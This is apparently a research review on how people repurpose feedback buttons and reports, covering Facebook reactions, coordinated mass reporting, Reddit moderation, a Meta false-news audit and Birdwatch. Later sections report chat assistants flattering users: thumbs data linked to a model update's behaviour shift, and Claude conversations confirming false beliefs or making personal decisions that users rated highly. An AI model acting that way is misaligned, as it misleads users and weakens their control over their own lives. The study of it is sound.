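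Email providers have responded to people reporting unwanted mailing lists as spam mainly by making it easier to unsubscribe. Gmail puts an unsubscribe link near the sender's name, and when someone reports a mailing list as spam, it can offer to unsubscribe them too. Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have also required bulk senders to support one-click unsubscribing and to keep their rate of spam reports below 0.3 per cent. A sender can break that rule if three readers in a thousand use the spam button to unsubscribe.

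Facebook changed how much certain people's presses counted, without changing the buttons. An unsubscribe button separates the two meanings before they reach the log, if people notice and use it.

### Counting anger as five likes

In 2016 Facebook added five reactions to the "like" button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Most of what is known about what followed comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports from these documents that, starting in 2017, the ranking formula counted each reaction as five likes. The engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so a post that prompted one must have made a stronger impression. Facebook also tended to set high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt, so the weight was not purely an estimate of what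 a reaction meant.

People who pressed "angry" were using the icon as it looked, but the formula treated their anger as a reason to show more of the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face, which the formula would have counted as a reason to show more of what the user disliked. The reaction was also ambiguous, because a reader might be angry at a post or share its author's anger about something else. One employee argued that posts that provoke anger could be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments.

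The effect of the weight is easiest to see in a simplified score that adds up the presses on a post. (The real formula also includes predictions and many other signals.) Imagine one post with 100 likes, and another with 30 likes and 20 angry reactions. The first always scores 100. The second one's score depends on the weight of "angry":

| Period | Weight of "angry", in likes | Score of the second post |
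|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 130 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 110 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 60 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 30 |

"Angry" was the least used of the six buttons. According to a 2020 document, people pressed it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even if each press counted as five likes, all the angry reactions together would have counted for only about 3 per cent as much as the likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, low-quality political news and "toxic" content. This makes them a large real example of content-dependent error.

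Before the launch, one employee asked whether the new weights would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, and a colleague replied that it was possible. Later evidence came from comparing reactions with other judgements of the same posts. An internal report of July 2020 found that "Haha" was also a problem. The more of these reactions a political or civic post had received, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. This is what one would expect if many people were using the button to laugh at the posts.

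Facebook was slow to act on its researchers' findings. In 2019, staff proposed giving reactions different weights, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out" because different weights would mean valuing some emotions more than others. But keeping the weights equal also involved a judgement, that an angry reaction should promote a post as much as a loving one.

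In the meantime, Facebook tried to reduce the harm at a later stage by introducing a penalty in April 2019 for posts that attracted disproportionate anger. It is unclear from the documents where the penalty applied or what it achieved. Penalties in general did little to demote the highest-scoring posts, because the ranking score had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and a post that lost half of that would still have enough to reach the top of a feed.

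When Facebook finally cut the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. Of the cases here, this one has the clearest evidence that reinterpreting a button changed what a system showed people. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from "angry", because Merrill and Oremus give no effect sizes and Facebook made other changes to the formula at about the same time. For example, it raised "love" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people often used to push posts up the feed.

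Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline of the Washington Post article, pointing out that all five reactions had the same weight, so Facebook had not singled out anger for promotion. That is correct, and it makes the case more useful as evidence about buttons, because it shows that engineers could cause harm by giving five different emotions the same meaning, without anyone favouring anger.

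### Reporting by arrangement

In all these cases, people mostly pressed the buttons independently. In coordinated reporting, many accounts report one target by arrangement, whatever its content. Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) describes a network in Pakistan from which the company removed 453 Facebook accounts, 107 Instagram accounts, 103 Pages and 78 Groups. The vast majority took part in coordinated reporting of people and posts that criticised Pakistan's government or supported India.

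Facebook shared part of the network with researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory three days before removing it. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. Organisers chose targets in small private Groups, then posted lists of up to 80 profiles in larger ones, with links to Facebook's reporting page for each profile. They told members to use only fake accounts, at least two each, and to write "Done" when they had finished. The targets included atheists, critics of the Pakistani military and members of the Ahmadi religious minority.

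Members also had a browser extension, Auto Reporter, that filed the reports for them. It paused for a minute after every ten reports, presumably to keep Facebook from noticing the automation. The extension had more than 2,000 users, and its developer said openly that it was for reporting "anti-Islamic" and "anti-Pakistani" accounts.

The organisers often boasted of getting accounts suspended. Grossman and colleagues identified 208 targeted profiles that were no longer online, but could not establish that the reports were the cause. Many of those profiles had deliberately insulting fake names, which broke Facebook's rules, so some of the reports were probably accurate even though the network had chosen its targets for their opinions. A prominent human rights activist and an Ahmadi association still had their accounts after a member of the network reported them. The network's success rate can't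 be calculated because there is no count of everyone it reported.

Facebook says only that it found the network through an internal investigation. Grossman and colleagues describe evidence mainly from the Groups and Pages where members planned their reports. Individually, those reports could have looked like ordinary complaints about hate speech or fake accounts.

Attackers have made similar use of copyright complaints, which also let one user trigger action against another. These complaints usually require a form and a claim of ownership, so they are not feedback buttons in the sense used here. Another report from the Stanford Internet Observatory describes a network of 268 accounts, suspended by Twitter in 2021, that supported the Tanzanian government and had filed copyright complaints against activists.

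A more recent case comes from Albania, where protests began in May 2026 against a luxury development on a protected stretch of coast. At the end of August, Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* reported dozens of confirmed cases in which platforms had removed posts or restricted accounts connected with the protests. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints. Some accounts received several notices within minutes, and in at least one case the person filing the complaints admitted being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts.

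Other organisations' reports support parts of this account. *H Meta μπλοκάρει λογαριασμούς στο Instagram* (2026), from the Greek news outlet Skai.gr, reports that users said they had received copyright notices even for material they had created or recorded themselves. *Albania, voices of the "Flamingo Revolution" face online attacks and account shutdowns* (2026), from the regional news site OBCT, describes how a sharing feature failed for one protest page and, within days, the trouble grew into a series of removals and restrictions on Instagram. Press freedom groups then called on the platforms to protect such accounts in the European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* (2026).

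Repro Uncensored says that Meta's systems carried out removals automatically, before anyone had established whether the complaints were legitimate. If so, human review, the main safeguard against groundless reports, came too late to prevent the removals. The group is campaigning for the people affected, and its conclusion that the complaints were coordinated rests largely on their timing and pattern. The admission of payment is stronger evidence, but it concerns one person. None of these accounts shows whether Meta later used the removals to train its detectors, which is how a false complaint would cause a lasting error in a learned system.

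Takedowns and campaigns also reveal little about how ordinary people use a report button. A later section covers an audit of 8,975 reports that is better suited to that question.

### What the companies left out

Nearly all the evidence about Facebook's buttons comes from Facebook, and the company had reasons to be selective. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when, according to its own documents, they counted five times as much. Merrill and Oremus note that Facebook does not publish its weights, and often justifies this by saying that people with bad intentions could use them as a playbook. The concern is reasonable, given how quickly publishers learned to ask for likes once likes made posts spread. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a claim that a button now works properly.

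Platforms have published so little that even careful readers have got the details wrong. TheWrap wrote that wrongly reporting true stories raised a user's score, but Lyons had described the reverse. Techdirt, while correcting the Post, wrote that Facebook's 2018 cut applied only to "angry", but Merrill and Oremus had reported that it applied to all five reactions.

Platforms have disclosed least about what the models learned. Tas and Wang did not say how much they reduced the weight of a superhider's hides, or how the change affected the ranking's accuracy. Lyons did not say how many true stories partisan reports had sent to fact-checkers. OpenAI is a partial exception, because in its account of its April 2025 update it described thumbs data as a probable cause of a change in a model's behaviour. The findings about "angry" would probably have stayed inside Facebook if Haugen had not released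 them.

Companies can also only disclose misreadings they have noticed. Facebook's engineers could recognise the superhiders because many of them had liked the posts they hid. A user who hid every post to archive it but never pressed "like" would have looked like someone who disliked everything they read.

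## What users and moderators say the buttons are for

An engineer could have identified that last user by asking why they hid posts. Researchers have asked users of several services similar questions, and the answers suggest four main reasons for repurposing a button: the control people want is missing, the label is ambiguous, the button seems to do nothing, or the press is meant for another person.

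### Why people pressed Twitter's star

The most detailed count of reasons concerns the star that Twitter users could once press to mark a tweet as a "favourite". Meier, Elsweiler and Wilson (2014), in *More than Liking and Bookmarking?*, surveyed 606 Twitter users, most of them through an online survey platform. Only 395 knew about the star, and 290 had used it. The survey asked why they favourited tweets in general. It also asked them to paste in the last tweet they had favourited and explain that choice, which depends less on memory. The researchers sorted 331 answers into categories, with some answers in several:

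| Reason | Times coded |
|---|---|
| Liking the tweet | 206 |
| Saving it for later or as a memento | 75 |
| Interest in its topic, link or picture | 58 |
| Personal relevance, such as a reply to the user | 49 |
| Communicating without words | 40 |
| An emotion the tweet caused | 40 |
| Who wrote it | 31 |
| A choice between favouriting and retweeting | 16 |
| Entering a competition | 13 |
| No particular reason | 6 |
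| Accident | 3 |

Twitter's help page said the star was for telling an author that you liked their tweet and for saving the tweet for later. Bookmarking was therefore an intended use, but a model that treated every star as praise would still have misclassified it. People also didn't always go back to the tweets they said they were saving. Among those who knew about the star, 77 per cent rarely or never opened their list of favourites. Excluding people who had never favourited anything, the share is still at least two thirds.

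### When the control is missing

Many people want to tell a feed what to show next, and they use whatever buttons are available. In the survey by Cen and colleagues, one participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Another deliberately clicked "like" on YouTube videos they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they did, so that the algorithm would keep offering new things. A "more variety" button would have suited this person better.

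It is hard to say how common this is. The survey's estimate that 47 per cent of participants behave strategically on real platforms is an average from ten separate sessions in which ChatGPT classified their written answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question may also have encouraged people to say yes, since it asked whether they try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. The estimate also includes tactics that don't involve buttons, such as private browsing and keeping several accounts.

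Li and colleagues found much less use of likes to steer recommendations. Their 34 interviewees were mostly aged 18 to 25 and used Chinese apps such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. To change their recommendations, 21 had marked posts as "not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 had searched for something, and only two had liked a post. The sample is small, but the results suggest people are less likely to repurpose the like button when they know other ways to steer their recommendations.

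Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's feed with accounts they controlled. "Not interested" was the most effective explicit signal for getting rid of unwanted content, but TikTok had made it hard to find in the interface, so users who never find it have to rely on other signals.

Users choose which signal to send based on how they think the feed works. Researchers call these beliefs folk theories. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their feeds, and recorded ten folk theories. Participants made plans that depended on their theories, so two people who want the same thing from a feed may press different buttons.

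Folk theories can also be wrong. TikTok users commonly assume that a like immediately influences which videos come next. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) compared the videos that TikTok recommended just before and just after each like. The earlier videos usually resembled the liked video more closely than the later ones did. A run of similar videos may make people more inclined to press "like", and they may then assume the like caused the similar videos they notice. Likes may still affect the feed, since Kaplan and colleagues found that it responded to explicit signals.

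### When the message is for another person

People use public buttons to communicate with each other as well as with the software. In the Twitter survey, 27 of the 40 mentions of wordless communication concerned agreement or approval, often from people who didn't want to retweet the message to all their followers. Others used the star to show that they had read a message. One respondent had asked a question, received several answers and favourited them all instead of replying. Another used the star to end a conversation, much as users of Meta's assistant later did with the heart.

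Hayes, Carr and Wohn (2016), in *One Click, Many Meanings*, studied such one-click responses through focus groups with 25 people and interviews with 26. They distinguished "faithful" uses, which follow a feature's purpose, from "ironic" uses, which depart from it but need not be sarcastic. They concluded that a click may reveal as much about the relationship between two people as about the post. In *As social support* (2016), Carr, Wohn and Hayes found that recipients interpreted the same click differently depending on who sent it and in what situation.

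But most clicks may mean roughly what they appear to mean. In *Assessing the cognitive and communicative properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes*, a survey of 255 people aged 18 to 24, respondents rated likes and every reaction except "angry" as more literal than not. The exception suggests that even if the Facebook formula described earlier had treated "angry" as anger, it would sometimes have been wrong.

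People may also avoid pressing a button out of concern for others. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees avoided "not interested" because she thought that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it. She swiped past such posts instead, so not pressing the button looked the same as having no objection to them.

Some messages are hostile. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) examines two forums where volunteer Reddit moderators ask one another for help. A keyword search narrowed 41,256 threads to 3,321 that might concern hate or harassment. The researchers then coded randomly selected relevant threads until no new themes appeared, for a total of 115 threads with 2,740 comments.

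One moderator believed that two or three former members were downvoting almost everything in a community. Most posts on its front page had no upvotes or a negative score, so the community looked bad to visitors. These downvotes seem to have been motivated by a grudge, although a downvote is supposed to be a judgment of the post.

Other users typed racist, homophobic or threatening text into the form for reporting a post. Reddit doesn't tell moderators who filed a report, so people can use the form to insult them anonymously, and moderators have to read the reports to do their work. Some people also filed false reports, either to fill the moderators' queue or to get an account suspended.

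Some Reddit users harassed people by buying awards for their comments from accounts with offensive usernames, which Reddit displayed beside the comments. Moderators couldn't remove the username alone, so they had to leave it up or delete the victim's comment. A ranking model that treated awards as praise would have learned to promote comments that harassers had targeted.

These cases show how people can use the buttons but not how often they do, because moderators go to these forums with problems they can't solve themselves and the researchers selected threads about abuse. The moderators also had to infer the motives of the people they complained about.

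### When the label is ambiguous

The same forums provide an example of a confusing label, Reddit's "report abuse" category. Reddit meant it for reporting people who misuse the report button, for example by reporting harmless posts, but a hurried user could read it as "I want to report this abuse". One moderator chose it when trying to report an abusive comment that another moderator had already reported. The moderator thereby accused the other one of misusing reports by mistake, and Reddit suspended the accused moderator.

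The moderator who chose the wrong category acted in good faith and didn't know that Reddit interpreted the choice differently. Such mistakes follow a pattern, because people who misread the label this way choose it when they see real abuse, which is also when someone else is likely to have filed a proper report. A system that used these complaints to learn which reporters to trust could end up distrusting the most accurate ones.

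Frik and colleagues found that many generative AI products had unclear wording and that their feedback tools were often hard to find. For the review, 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three products on eleven aspects of usability. The researchers also tested their own prototype with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. The review is good evidence that the forms are confusing, but the researchers did not measure how many button presses the confusion changes.

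### When the button seems to do nothing

People who think a button doesn't work may press it repeatedly, give up on it or look for another. Two of Li and colleagues' interviewees said they often had to press "not interested" several times before similar posts became much rarer. One of them speculated that the platform was testing whether users noticed a small reduction before it made a larger one. She also began using the button less because its effect disappointed her. The number of presses therefore partly reflects how well people think the button works, so repeated presses can be mistaken for intense dislike and giving up for contentment.

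Users are similarly frustrated when they report abuse. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* takes its title from how writers and journalists described reporting harassment to platforms. PEN America campaigns for free expression and wants platforms to improve their reporting tools, but academic researchers heard the same complaint in interviews.

Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had reported a social media post within the past month, giving priority to members of marginalised groups, who are more likely to encounter online abuse. Several participants said that platforms had promised to act on a report and then done nothing, or had never replied. Some reported less as a result. One participant instead "liked" offensive posts, believing they would then go viral, more people would report them and the platform would review them sooner.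 A feed that learned from those likes would have promoted the posts he wanted removed.

### The flag as a compressed complaint

Reports are often called flags, after the icon on many report buttons. In *What is a flag for?* (2014), Crawford and Gillespie argue that a flag compresses many different complaints into one signal. Their opening example is a still of two men kissing from the British soap *EastEnders*. Several Facebook users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised. Anyone who simply objected to seeing two men kiss would have had to file a complaint that Facebook's rules recognised.

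The categories a site offers limit what people can say. The video service Vine let users flag a video with a single tap, but not give a reason. Flickr asked only whether a photo had the right rating, so users couldn't use the flag to say that it should be removed. YouTube had menus, submenus and a text box, but Crawford and Gillespie point out that it still had no flag for a video that was troubling but worth keeping.

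Crawford and Gillespie add that the absence of a flag is just as hard to interpret. People who don't flag a video may approve of it, not care, or think flagging is pointless. Others are offended but believe the video should stay up. Dividing flags by views therefore doesn't give the share of viewers who object.

Crawford and Gillespie also argue that this ambiguity is useful to platforms. A company can cite flags as the will of its community when it removes a post, and explain them away when it wants to keep one. Organised groups can exploit the ambiguity too. From 2007, a group of bloggers ran "Operation Smackdown", which gave supporters instructions for flagging pro-Muslim YouTube videos as promoting terrorism. Crawford and Gillespie conclude that neither flags nor views clearly express what a community thinks.

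The essay relies on selected cases, but the interviews by Zhang and colleagues test parts of it and support its claim about compression. Participants typically judged a post wrong by their own conscience, then looked for the closest category. Few consulted the platform's rules. Some flagged posts because a friend asked them to, and one said he might do so "without even checking it".

The interviews also support the point that users don't always flag posts they want removed. One participant thought a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying should come down, but she didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to regard it as an opinion.

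Most of the complaints, though, were the kind platforms ask for. Participants reported racism, sexual harassment, nudity, impersonation and spam. Their personal standards overlapped with the official categories, even if they hadn't read the rules. Not everyone wanted more categories, and one participant wished for a single report button with an optional comment because choosing a category was extra work. Longer menus might make each report clearer but discourage people from reporting.

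Reports can be useful even when their meaning is unclear. For *Wisdom of Two Crowds* (2023), Bozarth, Im and colleagues interviewed 18 Reddit moderators about misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Almost all relied heavily on user reports to find posts that might be false, although they also described people abusing the report system. Moderators can read a post before deciding what to do, so a report only has to identify something worth checking. The ambiguity does more damage when a model learns from reports directly.

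Bozarth and colleagues also cite an internal Twitter study that found that only 10 per cent of COVID-19 posts flagged as misinformation broke Twitter's rules. Some users may have sincerely mistaken a true post for a false one, and others may have correctly flagged a false post that the rules allowed, so the study doesn't show that people repurposed the other 90 per cent of flags.

The claim that platforms benefit from ambiguity is harder to test by interviewing users. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants thought companies offered flags to protect people, while one thought the button merely gave users the feeling of having a say. Neither view is evidence of what the companies intended.

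The argument also applies to the thumbs in a chat assistant. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed ChatGPT's feedback tools. They concluded that the design encourages quick, frequent comments on performance and discourages discussion among users. A person who objects to how a company uses AI can press thumbs-down, but that attaches the objection to one answer. The survey can't show how many ChatGPT users give feedback, because the researchers set out to recruit people who did.

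### From reasons to recorded presses

None of these studies shows how common each meaning is among logged presses. As with Facebook's "hide" button, a few people can account for most of the presses. In the Twitter survey, half of the respondents had favourited five tweets or fewer, while one had favourited 55,660, over thirty times as many as the less active half combined.

Meier and colleagues suggest that some people habitually favourite almost everything they see. "No particular reason" was coded only six times in the survey, but if the heaviest users were pressing the button out of habit, habit could explain most of the stars.

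People may also fail to report uses that they have forgotten or find embarrassing. Zhang and colleagues' participants knew that others misused flags, but none admitted doing it themselves. When a Daily Dot journalist asked about "hate-favoriting", Meier replied that the team had not considered it and that the results came only from what respondents had said.

Asking people about the last tweet they favourited helps them remember what they meant, but it counts a person with five favourites as much as one with 55,660. To estimate how common each meaning is, a platform would have to pick presses at random from its log and ask the people who made them what they meant, preferably within minutes. Heavy users would then appear in the sample in proportion to their presses, although people with something to hide could still lie.

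## Audits of reports, ratings and chat logs

In an audit, researchers take items from a log and judge for themselves whether the recorded feedback fits, instead of asking users to explain it. If someone reported a wedding photo as false news, for example, they probably meant something else. Audits can cover thousands of items without contacting users or relying on them to explain themselves honestly. But when an auditor disagrees with a user, either of them may be wrong, and the auditor still has to guess the user's reasons.

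### What people reported as false news

Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, audited the "false news" option on Facebook and Instagram. Both worked at Meta, which gave them access to records that outsiders can't see. They started with 97.4 million records of such reports, made in June 2020 by users in France, the UK and the US, and drew a random sample balanced by those users' country, gender and age. They then removed deleted posts and posts in other languages, which left 8,975 items.

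Outside fact-checkers had confirmed only 7 per cent of these items as false. The other 93 per cent of reports aren't necessarily wrong, because fact-checkers see only some of the posts that users report, mostly ones that have spread widely. They also changed some ratings as late as nine months after the reports.

Etienne and Çelebi therefore read every item themselves and checked whether it contained a claim that could be false, not whether the claim was false. A post about masks usually passes this test, but a couple's selfie does not. About 42 per cent of the items passed.

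They applied the test charitably. If any part of a post made a claim that someone could reasonably dispute, they assumed the user had reported the post because of that claim. They also counted claims regardless of how hard they would be to check, including an accusation that a neighbour had poisoned a cat, which no fact-checker would investigate.

These percentages count each item once, however many times users reported it. On American Instagram, only 0.2 per cent of the 83 million records were distinct items, so the average item appeared about 500 times. Etienne and Çelebi chose their sample to avoid such repeats. Items with a disputable claim tended to attract more reports than items without one, so the share of reports that fitted the button's purpose was probably higher than the share of items that did.

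In three months, 43 Instagram users each filed more than 1,000 false-news reports. One of them filed 1,175 reports on 37 items. Ten of those items were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight of them as false. Unlike Facebook's superhiders, who used "hide" for something other than its intended meaning, this user was better than most at using "false news" as Facebook intended. Giving less weight to everyone who reports often would have discounted some of the best reports. Counting each person once per item would still make sense, since this user reported each item about 32 times on average.

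### Four profiles of reporters

From what people had reported, Etienne and Çelebi inferred four profiles:

1. People who want moderators to act on false news. This is the intended use. Comments under some posts support it, with users writing "this is fake, report it" or linking to a fact-check.
2. People who want to annoy the person who posted. On American Facebook, 22 per cent of the items were opinions. Many others, in all three countries, made no claim at all, such as pictures of couples and selfies at the gym.
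3. People who object to something other than falsehood, such as nudity, violence or spam. Items of this general kind made up 23 per cent of the sample, and moderators had confirmed that 55 per cent of them broke a rule.
4. People who want to draw attention to a troubling situation, such as a post that accuses a named person of assault.

The evidence for the second motive is thin. Etienne and Çelebi suggest that people who reported couples and gym selfies may have been jealous. They base this on earlier research, which found that romance and body image often make people compare themselves unfavourably with others. But 7.5 per cent of the items with no claim involved an offence by the account, such as impersonation or spam. Someone who reports a selfie from a fake account as "false" has identified a real problem, even if "false news" is the wrong category.

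Confusion over the word "false" could also explain why people reported scams as false news. It is a weaker explanation for reports of nudity and violence, because Instagram users had to choose "inappropriate" and then scroll past categories that fitted such posts better to reach false news, the last of eight.

The fourth profile includes reports that may have meant the opposite of what Meta recorded. Some posts asked readers to report another person, such as someone the author accused of racism, but readers often reported the post itself. Some may have been trying to help the author by alerting moderators, and perhaps through them the police. A system that counted these reports would have treated that support as a complaint against the author. Other readers may have wanted to protect the person accused, and the post alone isn't enough to tell the two motives apart.

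### Dividing up the other 93 per cent

Etienne and Çelebi used the profiles to divide the unconfirmed items into four kinds of "noise":

| Group | Typical content | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed false | Claims that fact-checkers rated false | 7% |
| False noise | Other disputable claims | 35% |
| Quasi-noise | Spam, nudity, violence and other rule-breaking | 20% |
| Soft noise | Accusations, warnings, borderline jokes and images | 3% |
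| Hard noise | Opinions, some jokes, posts with no claim | 34% |

They attribute false noise mainly to sincere users who are poor at spotting falsehoods or don't know what fact-checkers look for. They suspect bad faith only in hard noise, and conclude that 62 per cent of the items were probably relevant to some kind of moderator. Quasi-noise would be useful if Meta sent it to the right moderators.

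(They also say that false noise and quasi-noise explain 55 per cent of the inaccuracy. But 55 per cent is the two groups' share of all items. Their share of the unconfirmed items is about 59 per cent.)

The 62 per cent figure depends heavily on the charitable reading. Headlines often contain factual claims, so about 40 per cent of the links in the Facebook sample counted as disputable. A partisan's report of an accurate article out of dislike would therefore usually be classed as false noise, along with sincere reports. Etienne and Çelebi acknowledge this and write that nobody can know whether a user believed a claim was false or believed it and disliked it. They add that some hard noise probably contained violations that moderators had missed, which would make their estimate too low. They measured neither effect.

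Their stated goal was to refute the idea that user reports are a poor signal, and their charitable rules favour that conclusion. They declared their jobs at Meta as a conflict of interest. They also did all the labelling themselves. In one reassuring check, 97 per cent of the items that fact-checkers had confirmed as false fell into their group of disputable claims.

The audit is therefore good evidence of how often reported items fit the button's stated purpose, but much weaker evidence of how often people repurpose the button. A partisan may report a false article only because it helps the other side, and that report would look correct in the audit. Nor is every report that doesn't fit a case of repurposing, since someone who reports an opinion may sincerely think that "false news" includes bad opinions.

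The mismatches cluster on particular kinds of post, which may be the most important result for a learned reward. Because the error depends on content, a model trained to predict false-news reports would learn to predict them for gym selfies.

The mix also differed between countries. On French Instagram, spam, scams and fake offers made up 58 per cent of the items, and only four items contained an obviously false claim, compared with 40 in the UK and 86 in the US. French users may have treated "false news" as a general complaint about fakes, which would be semantic drift between groups. Or they may have seen more spam and fewer hoaxes, which is closer to Etienne and Çelebi's explanation. In either case, an engineer who assumed that reports meant the same thing in France and the US would have sent fact-checkers many French items that were spam.

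### What ten counts can reveal

Etienne and Çelebi then tested whether a simple model could classify the posts from report counts alone. Instagram users can report a post under several headings, including spam, hate speech, nudity and "I don't like it". The model's input was the number of reports each post received under each of ten such headings. The four categories were disputable claims, content for other moderators, posts with no claim, and everything else.

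They trained the model on about 4,000 Instagram posts and tested it on roughly 450 others. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the posts the model puts in a group that belong there) with recall *R* (the share of the group's posts that the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The model scored 0.56 at recognising disputable claims and 0.63 at recognising content for other moderators, where 1 is a perfect score. Scores were higher within single countries, with 0.72 on disputable claims in the US and 0.84 on content for other moderators in France.

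The ten counts did add information, but the French F1 score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that put every post in that group would score at least 0.73. At least 58 per cent of the French posts belonged to the group, so such a model would have a precision of at least 0.58 and a recall of 1.

The approach is still promising because it uses some buttons to interpret another. If a post has many false-news reports and also many spam reports, the people who chose "false news" were probably looking at a scam. But the model learned to reproduce Etienne and Çelebi's labels, so its predictions are as charitable to reporters as those labels were. It predicts what kind of post people reported, not why they reported it. Etienne and Çelebi expected that weighting each report by the reporter's record would work even better, and Facebook said in 2018 that it was doing this.

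### Partisan flags that were mostly right

Etienne and Çelebi knew their reporters' age, gender and country, but not their politics. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) studied partisanship directly in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*. Their data came from Birdwatch, a trial in which Twitter let volunteers mark tweets as misleading, write notes explaining why and rate one another's notes. Volunteers were more likely to flag tweets from the other political side, and they rated notes from their own side more highly.

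The researchers asked professional fact-checkers to judge 57 of the flagged tweets. In 86 per cent of cases, at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading, according to MIT Sloan. "At least one" is a lenient standard and 57 tweets is a small sample, but the result is far from what random flagging would produce. Martel thinks partisanship gives people a good incentive to check facts.

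Partisanship can affect which tweets people check without making them wrong about those tweets, but the resulting flags can still mislead a model trained on them. In a hypothetical example, two political camps each post 1,000 misleading tweets. One camp has 300 volunteers and the other has 100, and each volunteer flags a different misleading tweet from the opposing camp. The smaller camp then has 300 flagged tweets and the larger camp has 100. Every flag is correct, but a model trained on them would learn that the smaller camp misleads people three times as often.

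In terms of noisy-label theory, almost no honest tweet is falsely flagged, but the chance that a misleading tweet goes unflagged depends on who posted it. An audit that checks only flagged tweets cannot detect this pattern.

Flagging an opponent's misleading tweet isn't repurposing, because it tells the designers what they wanted to know. Rating a sound note unhelpful because an opponent wrote it may be repurposing or honest bias, depending on whether the volunteer believes the rating. The later section on correction describes how Community Notes, as Birdwatch is now called, accounts for partisan ratings.

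### Thumbs for conversations that may do harm

Chat assistants have no fact-checkers who rate their answers, so an auditor needs another standard. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might weaken a user's control over their own life. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team checked whether a user might come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions. Examples include Claude confirming that a user's relatives are spying on them, calling a user's partner "toxic", and writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

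Claude models read the conversations, because reading them by hand would have been slow and exposed private material. One model discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as most programming help, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each danger. In a test, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

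Sharma and colleagues applied this method to 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three dangers, the rate was higher among conversations graded moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues plot the differences but don't give figures for them. The pattern was consistent across conversation topics, so it isn't just that people who ask about relationships rate more generously than people who ask about code.

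The team also looked for signs in the conversation that harm had already happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who had acted on Claude's advice against their own judgement gave far fewer. The definition partly explains the second result, because the researchers counted such a case only if the user expressed regret or something similar.

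These results mostly suggest biased rating, like the thumbs-up that ChatGPT users gave to agreeable answers, rather than repurposing. Users with regrets gave low ratings, which also suggests that people use the buttons to rate the conversation. If most people pressed them out of habit or to say goodbye, regret would make less difference to the ratings. But nobody asked these users what they meant, and some may have given a thumbs-up as thanks for company during a bad night.

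Another limit is that only some users rate conversations, and they may differ from those who don't. The grades also cover the conversation up to the rated message, so the user may have liked one part while a different part worried the grader. The most important limit is that each user rated only what Claude wrote, so a log can't show whether they would also have given a thumbs-up to a more careful answer. A trial that showed similar users different answers could settle this.

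In the monthly figures, the share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in July 2025. Over roughly the same period, worrying conversations became more common among those that users rated. Users may have been rewarding answers that were bad for them. But better models also make fewer simple mistakes, which would reduce the number of thumbs-down and make personal conversations a larger share of what people rate. A change in who was rating could also have contributed. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

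They tested whether a reward model shared the users' preference. They created 360 artificial conversations that invited a harmful reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply with the highest learned reward from increasingly large sets of candidates. The share of harmful replies among those picked stayed roughly level as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the reward model had favoured harmful replies.

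This reward model did not discourage harmful replies or encourage them much. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may explain why it favoured harmful replies less than one would expect from the thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues did not train a reward model on the thumbs ratings alone, so their experiment doesn't show how strongly such a model would favour harmful replies. They also warn that the model grading the replies was inconsistent.

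### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Users also give feedback in words, by typing "Great job!" or asking for a label that is missing from a chart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such comments in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat came from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their chats.

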